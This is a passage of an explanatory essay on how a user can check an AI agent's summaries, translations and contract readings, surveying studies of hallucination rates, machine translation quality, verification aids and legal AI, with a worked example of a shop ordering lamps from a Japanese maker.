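At the launch of the new test, Google's small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the figures are a bad guide to what an agent does today. Several of the models that Vectara highlights for their reasoning ability did worse than small, cheap ones, so a model's general ability is a poor predictor of how closely it keeps to a text. Rates were also consistently higher for complex articles and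 tended to rise with length. The documents that people most want an agent to read for them are often both long and complex.

These rates depend heavily on the detector. A detector that flags only 3.3% of a model's summaries can wrongly flag at most 3.3%, but the low rate doesn't limit how many unfaithful summaries it misses. If it catches only half of the unfaithful summaries and flags no faithful ones, the true rate is 6.6%.

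Tamber and colleagues provide some direct evidence on the ranking too, although it concerns the older test and an open version of the detector. They compared how Vectara's leaderboard ranked ten models with the ranking implied by human annotations on FaithBench. The leaderboard put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order. FaithJudge got six pairs wrong, but it had the advantage of annotations for the same articles. Most of the researchers were at Vectara, which makes their criticism of the company's own detector more credible.

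*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison with human writers, also scored content separately from style. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Chinese fiction, science news, sets of news articles, recorded academic talks and European Union law in 24 languages. For each source, three crowd workers saw one human summary and five from models, unlabelled and in random order. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six.

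The workers ranked the human summary above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those by GPT-5.4 and Claude on coherence. When the five models judged the summaries, with none judging its own, they preferred the human ones even more often than the workers did. Some of the human summaries may have been in the models' training data, but this is unlikely to explain the result, because the human summaries' lead grew when Liu and colleagues commissioned new ones.

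Half a point on a five-point scale is a modest difference, and these models were already good. The more worrying result for a user is that the models did best on coherence, which anyone can judge from the summary alone, and worst on the two qualities that nobody can judge without the source. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found models equal to people because they asked raters for a single overall preference, which lets fluent prose make up for missing content. A user who can see only the agent's report is in much the same position as those raters, except that the user has no source to consult.

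### Why the figures differ so widely

GPT-4o appears in both FaithBench and ReLay. In FaithBench, 39% of its summaries contained an unwanted error. In ReLay, when it had no information about the reader, the source supported about 95% of its claims. These results sound incompatible, but the first counts summaries and the second counts claims. If each claim has a 95.2% chance of being supported, and errors occur independently, the chance that a summary with ten claims contains at least one error is

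1 − 0.952¹⁰ ≈ 39%.

The close match is a coincidence, since the two studies used different material and errors in real summaries tend to cluster. Still, the match shows that the choice of unit alone can turn 5% into 39%.

The definition of an error matters almost as much. When FaithBench counts questionable and benign additions along with unwanted errors, GPT-4o's rate rises from 39% to 66%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rises from 49% to 84%, and it drops from fourth place to joint seventh among the ten models, because it often added background that readers would probably have welcomed. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect for human writers on science news, where the instructions invited them to explain technical terms. The human summaries scored below the models' average when every statement had to come from the source, but above it when the same statements were checked against outside knowledge.

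The choice of source texts can affect a model's measured rate of unfaithful summaries more than any other factor. FaithBench consists of passages on which detectors disagreed. Some of these passages were written to trick models, for example by describing two people with the same profession in one paragraph. Vectara's old test was mostly short news and encyclopedia text, while its new one includes long technical documents. The same model may therefore have a rate of a few percent on one test and over 50% on another.

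### From a benchmark to one contract

A hallucination rate is useful for choosing between agents before an order, but much less useful for deciding whether to approve the order. Like an agent's track record, it does not show whether the summary the owner is reading contains a hallucination.

The owner's document may also differ from the ones in the test. Benchmarks give the model a complete, clean text, but an agent can lose the renewal clause while opening or converting the contract, before the model starts writing. Vectara's instructions forbid inference, but the owner needs it to find out whether the returns rule applies to an order of 200 lamps. A summary that repeated the rule correctly would only partly answer that. The sources in these studies are also mostly in a language that the model handles well. Translation adds further errors, as do the particular difficulties of legal text.

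Approving the lamp order without a check stops being worthwhile once about 9% of orders are wrong, but published hallucination rates don't measure how many orders would be wrong. A summary counts as a hallucination if it gets any detail wrong, even one that makes no difference to the order, such as the year the maker opened its factory. It counts as faithful if every sentence is correct, even if it omits the 90-day deadline. The share of wrong orders could therefore be well below or well above the published rate, so GPT-5's rate of more than 10% doesn't rule it out, nor does Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 3.3% make it safe. A better detector would not show whether the share is higher or lower, because it would still check only what the agent wrote.

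## Translations judged by people who know only one of the languages

With enough patience, the shop owner could check a summary of the English contract against the contract itself. The owner can't do the same with the lamp maker's page, because it is in Japanese and the owner can read only the agent's English version. The owner can tell whether that version is good English, but this is a poor guide to whether it means the same as the Japanese.

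### Fluency and adequacy

Translation evaluators distinguish fluency, or how well the text reads in its new language, from adequacy, or how fully it conveys the meaning of the original. A reader who knows only the new language can judge fluency but not adequacy, which requires reading the original and comparing the two.

Suppose the agent translates the maker's rule against returning orders of fewer than 300 as "orders of 300 or fewer can be returned". This is correct English and sounds like an ordinary shop rule, but the agent has translated できません, "cannot", as "can", and 未満, "fewer than", as "or fewer". On its own, the number error would matter only to someone ordering exactly 300 lamps. The negation error is critical, meaning that it could change what a reasonable user would decide, because it would lead the owner to believe the shop can return 200 lamps when it can't.

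Errors in conditions and references can be just as hard to see. If the page limited returns to unopened boxes, a translation that left out "unopened" would still read well. Japanese sentences also often omit the subject, so a line about return shipping may not specify who pays. A translator has to supply "we" or "you", and either makes a natural English sentence.

Words that express a negation, a limit or a condition tend to be short, and replacing one with its opposite usually leaves a grammatical sentence on the right topic. Translation software often produces fluent text even when the meaning is wrong, so a reader may see no clumsy wording to make them suspicious.

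*Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru and colleagues, 2022) describes a dangerous error from a test of Google Translate on hospital discharge instructions. The English instruction was to "hold the kidney medicine", meaning stop taking it, until the patient had spoken to their kidney doctor, but Google Translate turned it into a Chinese instruction to keep taking it. Most translations in the test were acceptable. Deng and colleagues argue that this makes the rare error more dangerous, because good translations build trust and earlier research suggests that fluent but wrong ones do not reduce it.

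### Where machine translation stands

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human evaluations for 16 language pairs. For most pairs, professional translators marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. The guidance described 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect", according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025).

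| Translation from English into | Best machine system | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 94.2 | 88.7 |
| Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 |

Different people scored each language, so comparisons between rows are rough. The Maasai row is especially hard to interpret, because the human translation scored as badly as the best machine translation and the annotators' scores barely correlated with each other. Still, the gap between languages is large. Across all the systems evaluated, a passage of about 100 words averaged 0.2 major errors in Japanese and 1.7 in Icelandic.

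Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs and matched or beat the human translation in ten of them. However, the human translators worked from scratch, and Kocmi and colleagues note that the translations did not necessarily get the revision that a sworn translation would. Revision may make a considerable difference. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used software to rank the entries in the following year's comparison. Human translations made by correcting a draft had an average rank of 1.3, while those written from scratch averaged 13.3. An automatic ranking may simply favour polished text, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that a system that beats the human translations in such a comparison would also beat a careful translator.

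A system's score can also depend heavily on which texts it translates. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that the best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100 on the 2024 texts. The paper also presents software for picking out harder passages, which the organisers used to select much of the 2025 material. For *North Small Translate* (2026), people marked the errors of one strong system on both the 2024 and the 2026 texts. For widely used languages, the 2024 set was nearly solved, while the 2026 set was much harder, though the two evaluations used somewhat different annotators.

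In the 2026 comparison, annotators marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems and classed 49.1% of the errors as major, according to *In the Blind* (2026). That share is a poor measure of the best systems, because the pool included weak ones. WMT (2026) had announced that people would evaluate every submitted system instead of using automatic scores to remove the weakest. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that the strongest systems now surpass the human reference on accuracy, as judged by detailed human annotation.

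A current agent will therefore probably translate one short sentence about returns correctly, but these results don't provide an error rate for the lamp page. None of the 16 language pairs in 2025 were into English, and only one, Japanese to Chinese, was from Japanese. The texts included news, fiction, social media posts and speech, but no contracts or terms of sale. Speech had the lowest scores, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. An agent that works from a poor scan or a badly converted web page has a similar problem.

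An agent also has to do more than translate. It may have to search in Japanese for the page with the returns rule, and it may apply the rule without writing an English version. It may also have to use tool results in a language its user does not speak, such as a Japanese error message from the maker's ordering system. A high translation score suggests that the model understands the language well, but it does not measure how often an agent finds the right page or draws the right conclusion from it.

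### What readers notice without help

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what ordinary readers notice, using a game at a language museum in Washington, D.C. They analysed the results of 452 visitors. In the game, a fictional Spanish speaker had lost something in the museum and sent four messages describing where she had been. Visitors saw each message in Spanish with an English translation, which they rated as correct, unclear or problematic. They then chose which of two pictures matched the Spanish and said how confident they were.

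The first and last translations were correct. The two in the middle contained errors, and each visitor saw only one of three kinds:

| Kind of error | Example | Effect on the choice of picture |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase", for a sentence about a stringed instrument | None |
| Harmless adequacy | A change of meaning that still fits the right picture | None |
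| Misleading adequacy | "Write letters and signs of many languages", for a sentence about stepping on them | Points to the wrong picture |

In the last example, the right picture showed a floor covered in characters and the wrong one showed notes stuck to a wall.

Visitors with good Spanish noticed all three kinds of error. Those with some Spanish noticed the fluency errors but neither kind of adequacy error. Those with no Spanish did not rate any of the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones, even when the English was odd. This is surprising, because native English speakers had spotted the fluency errors when Xiao and colleagues checked the materials. Only 63 visitors knew no Spanish, or about 20 for each kind of error, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The result for the 353 visitors with some Spanish is firmer.

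When the translation was misleading, visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often, while those with good Spanish did as well as usual. People with less Spanish were less confident overall, but the type of error did not significantly affect anyone's confidence. Their caution gave them little protection because they were about as cautious with good translations as with bad ones. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who cannot read the original often rely on a faulty translation because they cannot assess it, not because they are sure it is right.

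The visitors learned after each choice whether it was correct. Those who had seen misleading translations were more likely to say that they had compared the Spanish with the English, but comparing them did not make up for not knowing Spanish. Their willingness to use the translator again averaged 2.90 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3.00 after harmless adequacy errors and 2.81 after fluency errors. Awkward but harmless English thus put people off about as much as errors that led them to the wrong picture. The shop owner may get no feedback, and will have even less reason to doubt a translation that reads well.

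This is low-stakes evidence from people who chose to visit a museum about language and then join a study, so they may read more carefully than most. But like the owner, they were reading a translation into their own language.

### How four aids work

Researchers have built several aids for people who know only one of the two languages. Most suit a sender, who can read the original but not the translation. Suppose the bicycle shop starts selling to Japan and wants its own returns rule. The owner writes "Orders of fewer than 300 cannot be returned", and software produces a Japanese sentence that means "orders of 300 or fewer can be returned".

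Error highlights come from quality estimation software, which scores a translation or marks errors in it without a human translation for comparison. The software compares the English with the Japanese, finds the words that seem wrong and gives each a severity. An interface then colours those words. In this example, it should colour the Japanese for "can be returned". The owner would see that something was wrong with those characters but not know what they meant.

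A language model produces an explanation by reading both texts and describing the quality of the translation in the owner's language. It might write that the Japanese reverses the rule and should say "cannot". This is the easiest aid to use, but the owner has to trust the model's account of the Japanese.

A back-translation is a translation of the Japanese back into English, usually by a different system. The owner compares "Orders of 300 or fewer can be returned" with their own sentence and notices that the rule has changed. But the back-translation might introduce a mistake that wasn't in the Japanese, or turn a bad translation back into what the owner meant.

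Question-and-answer tables use a method called AskQE. A language model lists the facts in the English original and writes questions about them, such as "Can customers return orders of fewer than 300?" It answers each question twice, once from the original and once from a back-translation of the Japanese. The table shows the answers side by side, here "No" and "Yes", and a colour shows whether they match. The owner doesn't have to search two similar sentences for the difference, but the table only reveals an error if one of the questions covers the mistranslated detail. Mistakes in the back-translation can also carry over into the answers.

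### What the aids did for people who could read the original

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared all four aids. They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and excluded one who failed the attention checks. Participants judged whether each of 20 Spanish translations of English sentences about COVID-19 was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person to review it first. They answered once without help and again after seeing an aid. Each participant saw only one type of aid, with 18 participants per type.

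Bilingual annotators had classed ten of the translations as safe and ten as needing review. An earlier project had inserted the errors into good translations. Of the ten needing review, six had an altered meaning, two had an omission, one had a harmful addition and one had a changed intensifier (a word such as "very"). Half of the safe ones had small flaws, such as a misspelling, so that participants could not simply reject anything imperfect.

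| Aid | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bad translations caught, with the aid | Good translations wrongly refused, with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 0.593 | 0.647 | 55% | 25% |
| Model's explanation | 0.634 | 0.693 | 68% | 29% |
| Back-translation | 0.603 | 0.716 | 62% | 20% |
| Question-and-answer table | 0.659 | 0.765 | 69% | 15% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. Every aid except error highlights produced a statistically significant improvement. Final decisions were significantly better with question-and-answer tables than with highlights or explanations, but not significantly better than with back-translations. The group with the tables also started out ahead, and its gain was just under 11 percentage points, slightly less than the 11-point gain with back-translations, so the study does not show which of the two is better.

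Before seeing any aid, participants caught 51% of the bad translations and wrongly refused 27% of the good ones. This is better than chance, presumably because Spanish shares its numerals and many words with English, but it may not be good enough to be useful. Using the earlier figures for the lamp order, someone with these rates would prevent about £51 of expected loss per order and forgo about £51 of expected gain. With the rates for the question-and-answer table, they would prevent £69 and forgo £29, a net benefit of £40 per order. These estimates assume that the rates carry over to other languages, documents and stakes, which the study did not test.

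Even with the best aid, participants accepted almost a third of the bad translations. Every group was better at recognising good translations than bad ones, although the difference was not significant in the group with explanations.

Participants who saw explanations caught nearly as many bad translations as those who saw tables, but raised almost twice as many false alarms. They were also the most likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, doing so in 13.3% of cases, compared with 10.0% for highlights, 7.8% for tables and 7.2% for back-translations. Ki and colleagues call this over-reliance on the aid. With explanations, it usually meant rejecting a good translation, which accounted for 31 of the 48 right answers that people abandoned. In the other 17 cases they accepted a bad translation, about the same number as with highlights or back-translations.

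Participants did not seem to notice this weakness. They rated explanations, back-translations and tables equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5. One person who received explanations wrote, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." Highlights scored lowest for helpfulness and highest for mental effort. One participant called them useless because they marked Spanish words without saying what the words meant.

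Ki and colleagues also combined accuracy and confidence into a score from −1 to 1. A right answer raised the score in proportion to the person's confidence, and a wrong one lowered it in the same way. The order was the same as for accuracy: highlights scored 0.239, explanations 0.353, back-translations 0.388 and tables 0.488.

No group looked at the translations a second time without an aid, so part of each improvement may have come from thinking again. The explanations and tables also relied on Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes in both, so the disadvantage of explanations may be smaller now.

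### Earlier results on back-translation

Earlier studies had disagreed about back-translation. According to Deng and colleagues, *Backtranslation feedback improves user confidence in MT, not quality* (Zouhar et al., 2021) found that it made people trust a translation more without helping them identify or improve poor ones. But *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru et al., 2023) found that it helped physicians detect critical errors more effectively than quality estimation scores did, according to Ki and colleagues.

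One possible reason for the conflict is that a back-translation only shows a difference, and the reader has to recognise that it matters. A physician who wrote "hold the kidney medicine", meaning pause it, and reads back "keep taking kidney medicine" will see the danger. Someone without that training may take the second version for a paraphrase. The tasks also differed, as one was to spot harmful instructions and the other was to improve poor translations.

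Clinicians use the same technique with human interpreters. Deng and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians in the United States, who often asked an interpreter to repeat in English what the patient had just heard. Some also compared how long the interpreter spoke to the patient with how long the English version took. They commonly asked patients to describe the treatment plan in their own words, which tests the patient's understanding as well as the accuracy of the interpretation.

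### When the user can read only the translation

Every participant in the study by Ki and colleagues was a sender who could read the original, whereas an agent's user is usually a receiver. The owner can read the English translation of the lamp page but not the Japanese original, so a back-translation into Japanese would not directly help. Ki and colleagues acknowledge this problem and outline how each aid would have to change for receivers.

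| Aid | What a sender gets | What an agent's user would get |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | Marks on words the sender cannot read | Marks on words the user can read |
| Model's explanation | Comments the sender can compare with the original | Comments the user cannot compare with the original |
| Back-translation | A second text in the sender's language | A second text in a language the user cannot read |
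| Question-and-answer table | Answers from the original and from a back-translation | Answers from the original and from the translation, both in the user's language |

Error highlights may suit the agent's user better. The owner would see a mark on "can be returned" and know which claim to doubt. This helps only if the software marks the right words, and in 2025 it did so poorly. Lavie and colleagues compared automatic marks with those of human annotators, using a score called F1 that is high only if the software finds most of the marked text and marks little else. The best system averaged 13.5%, while a second human annotator scored 47.5%. The annotators had marked about 28% of the text that the system marked, and the system found only about 11% of the text that they had marked.

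The human figure shows that experts also disagree about where an error begins and ends. For translations into Japanese, the second annotator scored only 12.0%, compared with 10.1% for the best software. A low score therefore does not mean that most marks are useless. But Lavie and colleagues report that automatic evaluators are weak on text that is fluent but unrelated in meaning to the original. This matters because the owner needs help with fluent translations that have the wrong meaning.

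Newer software finds more of the serious errors. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes an evaluator that recovered more major errors than a second human annotator in three language pairs from the 2025 comparison. Many of its marks fell on text that the annotators had not marked, partly because they marked few errors. An owner who sees marks all over a sound translation may start to ignore them. Suggested corrections could make the marks more useful. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) shows that fairly small open models can provide error marks and corrections together. If the owner saw "cannot be returned" offered as a correction for "can be returned", they would know what to ask the maker. A business could also run such a model on its own computers to keep a contract private.

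Omissions are also hard to highlight, because the translation may have no word to mark. One of the systems that Lavie and colleagues evaluated places an empty marker where the missing text should be. The owner would learn that something was missing there, but not what.

A model's explanation is easy to adapt, since the model only has to write it in the user's language, but the owner can't check it against the original. That check was the explanation's main safeguard in the study, where participants understood the English original. An explanation such as "the Japanese text forbids returns" is a second report about a page the owner still can't read. It can reveal a disagreement, especially if it comes from a different model, but the owner can't tell from it which model is right.

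Back-translation needs the most change, because translating the agent's English into Japanese and back gives the owner two English texts to compare without checking either against the maker's page. If the agent wrongly wrote "can be returned", a good system will translate the phrase accurately into Japanese and then back into the same English, and the match would reassure the owner about a false statement.

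A useful comparison has to start from the original Japanese. Software could translate the agent's English back into Japanese, compare it with the maker's sentence, and report any difference in English. Or a second system could independently translate the maker's page into English. If one translation reads "can be returned" and the other "cannot be returned", the owner can see the conflict without knowing Japanese and ask a qualified translator about that sentence. Deng and colleagues report that researchers have tried showing people two translations. Laboratory studies suggest that this can make people feel they understand more without adding mental effort, but the studies don't show whether people actually understand more.

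Two matching translations are only weak evidence that both are right. The systems that produced them may have been trained on similar texts and may therefore mistranslate the same phrase in the same way. If a converter removed a rule about returns before either system received the page, both translations will leave it out.

Question-and-answer tables seem the easiest to adapt. Ki and colleagues propose writing the questions from a "backtranslated source", which for the owner would have to be a separate English version of the maker's page. A model that reads Japanese well could also answer directly from the page, in English. For the question "Can customers return orders of fewer than 300?", the table would then show "No" from the page and "Yes" from the agent's translation.

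If the model writes the questions from the original text, an omission can show up as a question that the translation does not answer. Questions written from the agent's translation can only cover what the translation contains. Longer texts are harder to check this way. The study averaged 2.65 questions per example, and most examples were a single sentence. At that rate, a page of 30 sentences would produce about 80 questions. A person or a system would then have to choose the few that bear on an order of 200 lamps, which is as hard as deciding what a summary should include.

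None of these adaptations has the evidence that the original aids have. Xiao and colleagues studied people reading translations into their own language without aids, while Ki and colleagues studied aids with people who could read the source text. The owner has to draw correct conclusions from a translation's content, and Xiao and colleagues say that helping someone decide whether a translation is safe to share may not help with that. Japanese may also be harder than Spanish for an English speaker to check, because it has fewer familiar words.

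Agents' reports are often not translations, a case neither study covers. If the owner receives only "terms are standard, ready to order", there is no translated sentence for error highlights to mark or for a second translation of the page to match. A question-and-answer table could still work. For the question of whether the shop can return 200 lamps, it would show "No" from the maker's page and "not stated" from the agent's report. The owner would then have learned about the rule before approving the order, if the model had generated that question and interpreted 未満 correctly.

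## Legal text that can be read but not understood

The owner may find that an agent's summary matches the English lamp contract and still misunderstand the deal. A clause's legal effect is the rights and duties it creates or removes, given the rest of the contract and the law. Anyone who reads English can check a clause's wording, but working out its effect usually takes a lawyer, or at least somebody who has read all 40 pages.

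Words missing from a contract can also have legal effect. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, an American case in which a contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages, the indirect losses that follow from a breach. The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the contract's fee. A summary could have paraphrased every clause correctly without giving any sign of this risk.

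### How an accurate paraphrase misleads

Suppose the renewal clause of the lamp contract reads, "This Agreement shall continue for the Renewal Term unless the Buyer gives Notice at least 90 days before the Expiry Date, subject to clause 9.4." An agent might write, "The contract renews for three years unless you give 90 days' notice." This is a good short paraphrase of the clause, but other parts of the contract make it misleading.

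| Feature | In the lamp contract | What the paraphrase hides |
|---|---|---|
| Defined terms | "Notice" is a signed letter that takes effect when it reaches the maker's registered office. The "Expiry Date" is 31 March 2028. | An email does not count, and the first term is shorter than a year. |
| Cross-reference | Clause 11 requires the buyer to take 200 lamps in each year to 31 March. | Renewal means buying 600 more lamps. |
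| Exception | Under clause 9.4, a buyer with a "material" unpaid invoice cannot give Notice. | A dispute over a bill could block the way out. |
| Deliberate vagueness | The contract does not define "material". | Nobody can say in advance how large a debt is too large. |
| Governing law | Clause 22 applies Japanese law. | A British solicitor may be unable to say how a court would read the rest. |

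Defined terms are easy to miss because they often look like ordinary words. In *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*, Dewri (2025) gives an example from European data protection law, where "data controller" means the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data. Without that context, a language model may take the controller to be the person the data is about.

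Drafters often choose vague words on purpose because they cannot foresee every situation and want flexibility later. A plain-language version tends to remove this vagueness, which makes the text easier to read but less accurate. Dewri warns that models can turn "might" or "could" into "must" or "will". If the text says the maker "may" replace faulty lamps and the agent reports that it "will", the report describes a right to replacement that the owner does not have.

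Governing law can change a clause's effect without changing its wording. Japanese courts, for example, have sometimes required a supplier to have a good reason for ending a long-running supply relationship. A clause that lets the supplier end the contract at any time may therefore give it less freedom than the wording suggests.

### Two reports on one renewal clause

Suppose the owner signs on 1 June 2027 after reading the one-sentence paraphrase. The owner assumes the first term lasts a year and plans to send an email by 2 March 2028, 90 days before the end of May. That is two months too late, because the maker must receive a letter by 1 January, when most Japanese offices are closed. An email would not have counted on any date. The shop now has to buy another 600 lamps, and if it takes them 200 at a time, it cannot return any.

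A good report would start from what the owner has to decide:

> If you sign, you must buy 200 lamps by 31 March 2028. To stop there, get a signed letter to the maker's registered office by 1 January 2028. Aim for mid-December, because the office will probably close for the new year. Email does not count. If you miss the date, you must buy at least 600 more lamps by 31 March 2031. An unpaid invoice could block your letter if it is "material", and the contract does not define that word. Japanese law applies, so only a lawyer qualified there can advise you on it. (Definitions; clauses 9.4, 11, 14.2 and 22.)

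The date of 1 January and the figure of 600 appear nowhere in the contract. The agent derived them by combining several clauses with a calendar, and it could have made a mistake at each step. A faithfulness test that forbids inference might therefore score the poor report higher. The owner can look up the clauses listed at the end, but would still have to trust the agent that no other clause matters.

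### How well models read contracts

Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested whether models notice flaws in contracts. They produced more than 7,500 altered versions of real American contracts from two collections, using a language model to plant five kinds of flaw: ambiguity, omission, misused terms, broken structure and inconsistency. Some flaws conflicted with another part of the same contract, and others with outside law.

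In the simplest test, four models gave a yes or no answer on whether a contract contained any discrepancy. The table shows the results for omissions that conflict with the law, in the larger of the two collections. The paper gives accuracy, precision and recall, and the false alarm rates are calculated from them.

| Model | Flawed contracts flagged | Sound contracts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 49% | about 81% |
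| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75% | about 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | about 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | about 88% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best overall score in the paper because it flagged nearly every contract, including nearly all the flawed ones. Three of the four models flagged sound contracts more often than flawed ones. If a user refused every contract that one of those three flagged, a larger share of the contracts they signed would be flawed than if they had signed everything.

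Some of those alarms may have been justified, since real contracts contain ambiguities. The models are small and date from 2024 and 2025. A legal expert confirmed that the categories of flaw were realistic, but three language technology specialists checked a quarter of the flaws themselves. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a current agent can do.

A second result may hold true for longer. When the models had to explain the flaws, AI judges scored their explanations 3.5 to 4.4 out of 5 on average for clarity but only 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. Even the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time. As with fluent translations, a layperson can judge whether a legal explanation is clear but cannot tell what it leaves out.

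AI models seem better at finding bad terms when told which types to look for than when asked whether anything is wrong. In *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them*, Tsai, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) collected 1.8 million terms from 8,251 shopping sites and identified 22 types that could cost customers money. One site offered a free smartwatch for $6.85 shipping, but its terms added an $86 fitness app subscription. A version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on labelled examples caught 92.1% of unfavourable terms and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others. Models without this training also improved when the prompt listed the types.

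About 42% of the sites had at least one unfavourable term, but these made up only 0.5% of all terms, or roughly one of the 218 or so on an average site. At the false alarm rate from the test, the detector would raise about five false alerts for each real one, though the low overall count suggests that it does better on ordinary terms. The detector also covers only terms that are bad for nearly every customer, so it leaves out terms like the 90-day deadline that matter only to some.

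After an agent finds a clause, it still has to report it correctly. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) tested four models on 510 contracts. GPT-5.2 made an error of content in 51.8% of the clauses it found, and the other three models had similar rates. The judge was strict and counted a missing condition or exception as an error, so many of these reports were probably right in outline. But the owner lost 600 lamps because of conditions and exceptions.

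Models also report terms that a contract does not contain. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) tested whether Gemma-4 E4B, a small open model from Google, could tell if a contract supported, contradicted or did not mention a statement. When the contract did not mention the statement, the model wrongly chose one of the other two answers 43% of the time. A larger version of Gemma made this mistake about 28% of the time, so size helps, and the models that run commercial agents are much larger still.

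Models may make such errors partly because they know what contracts usually contain. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid a clause in each of 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed in 2026, and asked six models to pick the missing text from several options. The models were right 87% of the time, so an agent could give a convincing account of a clause it never read. The models also tended to choose the familiar term where a contract reversed it, and unusual terms are the ones the owner most needs to hear about.

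The answer can also depend on how the user asks the question. Dewri gave GPT-4o the privacy policy of the engineering body IEEE and asked whether a user could opt out of data collection. The model said yes and pointed to the unsubscribe link, although the policy only lets users control how IEEE uses their information. It also said that IEEE would erase a user's data on request, but left out the legal exceptions. It mentioned them once the question included the words "Provide a comprehensive answer." These examples show that such errors occur but not how often, and the model is now old.

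### Comparisons with lawyers

Models look better when compared with lawyers. *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Contract Law Evaluations* (Miller, 2026) describes a blind Stanford study in which 16 law professors assessed answers to contract law questions and preferred the AI's answer to a human one about 75% of the time. LeoDex's *Stanford Study* adds that the professors flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers as potentially harmful or misleading, compared with 12.1% of the human answers. However, the study tested knowledge of the law, and an agent that knows contract law well can still overlook a definition on page 3 of a contract.

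Most evidence on reviewing actual contracts comes from sources with a commercial interest. BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown* (2026), which reads like a press release, describes a test in which Ivo, a specialised tool, did almost as well as an experienced attorney and much better than the general-purpose Claude for Word. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), a vendor's study of its own model, cites an earlier test by the same team in which language models matched or beat junior lawyers.

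Models did less well in a test on Japanese contracts, which is closer to the lamp order. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) gave models a scenario and one clause from the other side's draft, and asked them to list the risks for their client. It scored the answers against three to six points per clause, taken from commentary by the lawyer-supervised committee that wrote the clauses. Claude Opus covered about 48% of the points. The paper's own model covered 24%, even though it got 83% of the items right when it drafted a contract from a list of agreed terms. Spotting what a clause might do to a client thus seems harder than drafting one from agreed terms. A practising lawyer might also have missed some of the points.

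Agents that work through whole files have a similar weakness. *Parthenon Law* (2026) analysed 1,251 runs in which an agent built on GPT-5.5 carried out legal tasks. The agent met about 80% of the marking criteria. It most often failed by missing facts or parties, then by getting numbers or dates wrong, and it misused legal rules less often than either. An owner may therefore need to pay more attention to whether the agent has the details right than to whether it understands the law.

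### Plain-language notes attached to the clauses

If neither the original nor a summary is enough, a reader could use both together. *TermSight* (Huang, August and Sundaram, 2026) presents a reading tool that does this for terms of service, the contracts people accept when they join a website. The tool splits each document into short passages and summarises each in at most 12 words. Clicking a summary takes the reader to the original passage. Colours show whether a passage favours the company or the user, and how relevant it is to that user. The tool also explains difficult phrases and illustrates them with invented scenarios.

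The researchers first watched 20 people read the terms of popular sites without the tool. Twelve found that section headings did not describe the content. One person skipped a section headed "Content", which gave the company rights over whatever users post. Three people read a company's own summary above its policy and found that it lacked key details. One of them discovered further down that the company could close an account for no reason.

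Another 20 people, none of them legal professionals, then tested TermSight. Each spent ten minutes reading one site's terms with it and ten minutes reading another site's terms in an ordinary document reader with a table of contents. The sites were Reddit and Poshmark, presented under false names, and each had 14 or 15 separate policies.

| Measure | Ordinary reader | TermSight |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions right, out of 6 | 2.15 | 2.00 |
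| Correct facts recalled | 1.30 | 1.54 |

Neither difference was significant. But all seven ratings of the reading experience rose significantly with TermSight, including how well people felt they understood the text and how confident they were that they had found the relevant information. Nineteen of the 20 participants preferred it. Participants were also more willing to read the original, and clicked through to it from a summary 17 times on average.

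Huang and colleagues included the questions mainly to check that the tool did no harm, and wrote them so that people had to read the original text to answer fully. With 20 participants, the study could have missed a modest gain. One explanation they offer is that there was too much text, since TermSight marked 172 of the 759 passages in the social media site's terms as relevant to the reader, too many to absorb in ten minutes. The summaries themselves seem to have been sound, as a manual check found few errors. Having them next to the original text made people feel better informed but did not measurably improve their understanding.

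### Terms bind people who have not read them

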